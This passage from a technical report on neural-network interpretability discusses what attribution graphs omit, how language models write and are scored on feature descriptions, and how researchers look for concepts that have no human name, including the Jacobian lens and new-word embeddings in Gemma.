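A user could compare both kinds of transcoder on the same prompt, though this requires training a second one. If their results differ, either or both could be wrong, but the user will know which step to test in the original model.

### How visible the omissions are

All three kinds of graph leave things out, but they differ in how easily a reader can notice it.

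| Graph | What training matches | What is missing | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | Positions of activations | Many textures and the final layers | The "none" component absorbs unexplained activations |
| VRX | Class scores | Anything outside the discovered concepts | The scores may differ from the classifier's |
| Attribution graph | The output of every MLP layer | Part of the activations, the causes of attention, inactive features | Error nodes, for the missing activations only |

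The "none" component could have measured what an explanatory graph misses, since the formula gives its share of every activation. Zhang and colleagues use it only to fit the nodes and don't report the total. VRX uses a placeholder for a known concept that is absent from a picture, but has no way to mark a concept that clustering never found, so the user gets no warning of the omission if the graph network's scores match the classifier's.

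Error nodes are a more direct warning. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words in its graph were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Anyone looking at the full graph could see that the explanation had failed.

The graph has no such mark for the fixed attention patterns. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the graph takes as given. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a fully connected graph for a full explanation.

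The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can determine the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and the features for a familiar name suppress them. The team found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for Jordan alone would omit the suppressed features by default, and a user would have to think of a second prompt to discover that they mattered.

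The simplified diagrams in the published case studies leave out more than the full graphs do. They show the supernodes that Ameisen and colleagues found most interesting, and often omit routine but necessary parts, such as the features that detect that a prompt is a sum. The team chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for. Readers can open the full graph for each example, but the diagrams themselves don't show error nodes.

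## Naming discovered concepts, and concepts that have no human name

Without labels, the graph for the Dallas prompt would read like "feature 14,302 adds 4 to feature 20,877". Even if the number were exactly right, a reader wouldn't learn that Texas was the step between Dallas and Austin. A program can raise or lower a feature without a label, but a person needs to know which inputs activate the feature, well enough to guess what it will do on a new input. A name conveys that knowledge briefly, and it can be wrong even when the feature is real.

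People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This is manageable for ACE's 25 clusters per class, although people often disagreed about what to call a cluster. Naming 1.5 million features at one minute each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

### Descriptions written by a language model

As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts, the sheer number of neurons led researchers to have a second language model propose the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method, which Feldhus and Kopf describe as the model for most later work, runs as follows:

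1. Collect the passages of text that activate a neuron most strongly.
2. Show them to GPT-4 and ask for a short description, such as "references to the 1980s".
3. Give a language model only the description and a passage, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the prediction is no help.

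About 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, where the team worked, says in a summary under the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons weren't very interesting. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

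A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or that the predicting model made poor use of a good description. OpenAI adds that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have words for. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the predicting model's own skill at spotting patterns.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on the texts its description picks out. The second replaced the neuron's value with its value on a different input. If a neuron represents years, for instance, the swap should change what the model does with the year. The paper calls its findings "inauspicious", even for the top 0.6 per cent of neurons.

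Naming features has become much cheaper since then. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also found the descriptions similar to human-written ones. Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to naming a whole dictionary, but users still need to know whether the names are right.

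### When the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a feature responds to sport in general, and most strongly to baseball. To keep the example short, each text has a single activation.

| Text | Actual activation | Predicted from "baseball" | Predicted from "sport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a baseball final | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profile of a baseball pitcher | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Report on a cricket match | 5 | 0 | 10 |
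| Report on a tennis match | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Court ruling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A language model that sees only the top two texts will write "baseball". The correlation score won't reveal the mistake, because it is 0.88 for "baseball" and 0.85 for "sport". Large activations dominate a correlation, so a name that fits only the texts with the strongest activations can score higher than one that fits all the texts.

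In detection scoring, a newer method, a language model reads the description and predicts only whether each text would activate the feature. "Sport" leads to correct predictions for all six texts, and "baseball" for four. Other newer methods score purity and coverage separately. Purity is high when a description covers only things the feature responds to, and coverage is high when it includes everything the feature responds to. "Baseball" is pure here, but it covers only half of the texts that activate the feature.

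The strongest examples can also share something unrelated to the concept. In Sharma's aircraft network, one feature responded mostly to landing gear, but its 50 strongest examples all showed Boeing 737s. Someone who looked only at whole pictures could easily have named the feature "Boeing 737". In AxBench, features picked with labelled examples detected concepts far better than features picked by their descriptions, which suggests that poor names are common.

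Feldhus and Kopf note that language models also often write summaries too broad to capture what a feature responds to. Taking examples from the whole range of activations should help with names that are too narrow, and one recent method allows a feature several descriptions instead of only one.

None of this establishes what a feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the same description of its inputs would fit both. Output-based scoring addresses this by activating the feature artificially and checking whether the model's output changes as the description implies. Feldhus and Kopf consider this the most rigorous kind of test, but say that most automatic scores still measure only correlation.

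When naming concepts, language models may favour simple descriptions, such as the names of cities, over abstract ones, such as subject-verb agreement. If so, a dictionary of automatically named concepts would make a network look more like a list of familiar things than it is.

### How many names a reader can use

An explanation with too many concepts is hard to read, even if their names are correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the limit at 32 concepts, beyond which their participants found explanations much less useful. The attribution graph for the acronym prompt needed 55 nodes to reach a completeness score of 0.70, so a reader who stopped at 32 would miss a good part of the computation. This comparison is rough because the study tested explanations of images and didn't include attribution graphs.

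The limit applies only to what a person reads at one time, so the dictionary itself can be larger. M-CBM has 2,648 concepts for ImageNet but can explain a prediction with about five, which suits someone who wants to know why one picture got its label. An auditor who wants to know everything the network has learned must read the whole list, or group the concepts and read the group names. Grouping loses detail, because a reader can't tell from the name "digital" which spellings or contexts each concept in the group responds to.

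### Chess concepts that players didn't have

All these names come from words people already use. A network that outperforms people may rely on concepts for which they have no words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won both the game and the match. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern lay behind the move, and say that people don't yet understand it.

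Researchers have studied the question more systematically in AlphaZero, a later program that also plays chess at a superhuman level. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players already had, such as the safety of the king, and found activations that track them. Like TCAV, this kind of search can't find a concept that isn't on the researchers' list.

The part of a network's evaluation that known concepts don't explain can still show where to look for new ones. Suppose a formula built from known concepts comes close to the network's evaluation of 950 positions out of 1,000. In the other 50, the network may be using a new concept, a familiar one that the formula omits, or a combination of familiar ones that the formula can't express. A large remainder is therefore a reason to search further, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a concept people don't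 have.

In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched directly for chess concepts that players didn't already have but could learn and apply to other positions. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the teaching succeeded.

Teaching a concept is a useful way to test it because the concept doesn't need a name. A player can show that they have learned it by finding the right move in an unfamiliar position, even if nobody can put the idea into words. Practice alone can also improve a player's results, so the most convincing test would compare the players with others who had practised on unrelated positions.

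The four champions are also a very unusual group. Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice as deliberate, because people learn best what is just beyond their present ability, and few other players are close to AlphaZero's level. Most chess players might learn nothing from the same positions. Selecting concepts that people can learn also excludes any that nobody can, so the study shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but it doesn't show how many they can't.

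### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words for what such searches find, because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation that matched human judgements of sentiment fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name could lead readers to assume that the neuron treats every text as a person would. A new word would remind them that the neuron's activation only partly matches human judgements.

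A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete description of a network's circuits to a word for the exact position of every chair around a table, which would be too specific to reuse. A word that applied to almost everything would convey too little. Good new words fall in between, and people can combine them with the words they already have.

A longer description might serve in place of a new word. Mu and Andreas's program described one unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but once someone has noticed the vertical rails, the unit needs no new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with, as we would find if we had to do without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it gives weaker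 support to the title of their paper, since a clumsy description can still be understood.

They also reject the idea that models' concepts will become more like ours as the models grow, arguing that superhuman systems will by definition do things that people can't. But superhuman performance doesn't always require unfamiliar concepts. For example, a calculator multiplies faster than anyone by following rules that people wrote.

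To test the proposal, the team added new words to Gemma, one of Google's language models. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The team created an embedding for the new word w, wrote prompts that contained it, and paired each prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Training then looked for

the embedding of w that minimises the average of loss(x, y₊, y₋),

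with every other number in the model held fixed. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirement on the test prompts when they used "ensure", but met it much more often when they used the new word.

Another new word was meant to produce more varied answers. The team asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 and measured how often it found a hidden number. Ten random guesses would find it 69 per cent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

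These two words convey a human concept to Gemma. A third was meant to show people what Gemma considers a good answer. The team had Gemma write several answers to each prompt and score them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. For a tiramisu recipe, the good answer was effusive, and the bad one was a refusal to give a recipe.

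The new word affects the model, and it combines with "extremely" and "not" even though its training included no negated examples. But people can say what they learned from it in existing words, namely that Gemma favors effusive answers and disfavors refusals. A comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the new word adds anything. Unlike the chess study, none of the three experiments involves a concept that people lacked. Readers also still have to learn what a new word means from examples.

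### Starting from the model's own vocabulary

Most methods in this report find a direction first and look for a name afterwards. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start with the name. For every token in a language model's vocabulary, they look for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The token serves as the direction's name, so nobody has to describe the direction.

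They call the technique the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. Write h for the activations of layer l at position t, and h_final for those of the last layer. The team ran 1,000 texts through the model and averaged

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t)

over all texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for the vocabulary are

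scores = W_U J_l h,

where W_U is the table with which the model itself turns its last activations into a score for each token.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (2, 1), and the rows of W_U J_l are (1, 0.5) for "spider" and (0.2, 1) for "ant". The score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for "spider" and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for "ant", so "spider" ranks first. Averaging over many texts matters because a direction might promote "spider" in one sentence for reasons peculiar to that sentence.

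Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. When researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

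The method selects these directions for their effect on what the model writes, so that effect is unsurprising. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the swapped word is not the answer. To check whether the "ant" direction simply contains a little of "6", the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth.

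Around 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and together they explain at most 10 per cent of the activations' variance. To see what the rest does, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken middle step by averaging activations, without using the lens. They then split it into a part that the J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part carried roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-lens directions.

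The other 90 per cent of the variance may still be important, and it may still be describable in human words. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage that has line breaks, it breaks the lines at about the right width, which requires some record of their length. No numbers appear in the lens during this task, and swapping the number directions doesn't move the breaks. When the team asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore uses an ordinary human concept, the number of characters in the line, whether or not it appears in the lens.

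The J-lens finds concepts the model uses for certain kinds of reasoning but misses much of its routine processing, so users can't treat its output as a complete list of what the model represents. When researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a text about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero.

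The names are also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable.

The method in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) doesn't require the user to supply labels or train an extra model, but the user needs access to the network's weights and must choose which layers to read. Anthropic studied its own models. The paper says the company has released code and a demonstration on models with public weights, so others can check whether the results hold elsewhere.

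### Telling an unnamed concept from an artefact

Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some of the lists, even in the middle layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise. The same doubt applies to any direction that nobody can name. It can be interpreted as alien knowledge or as a product of the method, depending on whether the reader believes in machine concepts.

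In 2018, Adebayo, Kim and others found that neither people nor researchers' measures could distinguish some heat maps of a trained network from those of an untrained one. Hewitt and colleagues, who include Kim, write that the maps may really be the same, or that the measures may be unable to capture the machine's concepts. They lean towards the second explanation. Both are possible, but the second needs evidence of its own, because otherwise the same argument could be used to defend any method whose output nobody can understand.

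An untrained network is a good control because it has learned nothing. Anything a method finds there comes from the method, the inputs or the network's design. Sparse autoencoders yield concepts with plausible names even on untrained networks, so a plausible name doesn't prove that a concept is real. Agreement between random seeds doesn't prove it either.

Changing the direction in the trained network is more informative, provided someone predicts the result first. Without a name, the prediction has to come from examples. If a direction is strongly active on one set of inputs, suppressing it should change the outputs for new inputs of that kind more than for other inputs, and more than suppressing a random direction of the same size would. A blend of two real concepts could pass this test. If the direction mixes stripes and grass, the inputs that activate it most may fall into two groups,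 and suppressing it may change the zebra score in only one of them.

People can help evaluate a direction without naming it. One group could study inputs on which the direction is strong or weak and then sort new ones, while another group does the same for a random direction. If the first group does better, the direction follows a pattern that people can learn, and someone may eventually find a word for it. If the first group does no better, the direction may be an artefact or may be too difficult to learn, and only its effect on the network's outputs can help to decide which. A direction that clearly affects the outputs but that nobody can learn still belongs in the explanation, listed by number with its share of the output, so that readers can see how much of the explanation they don't understand.
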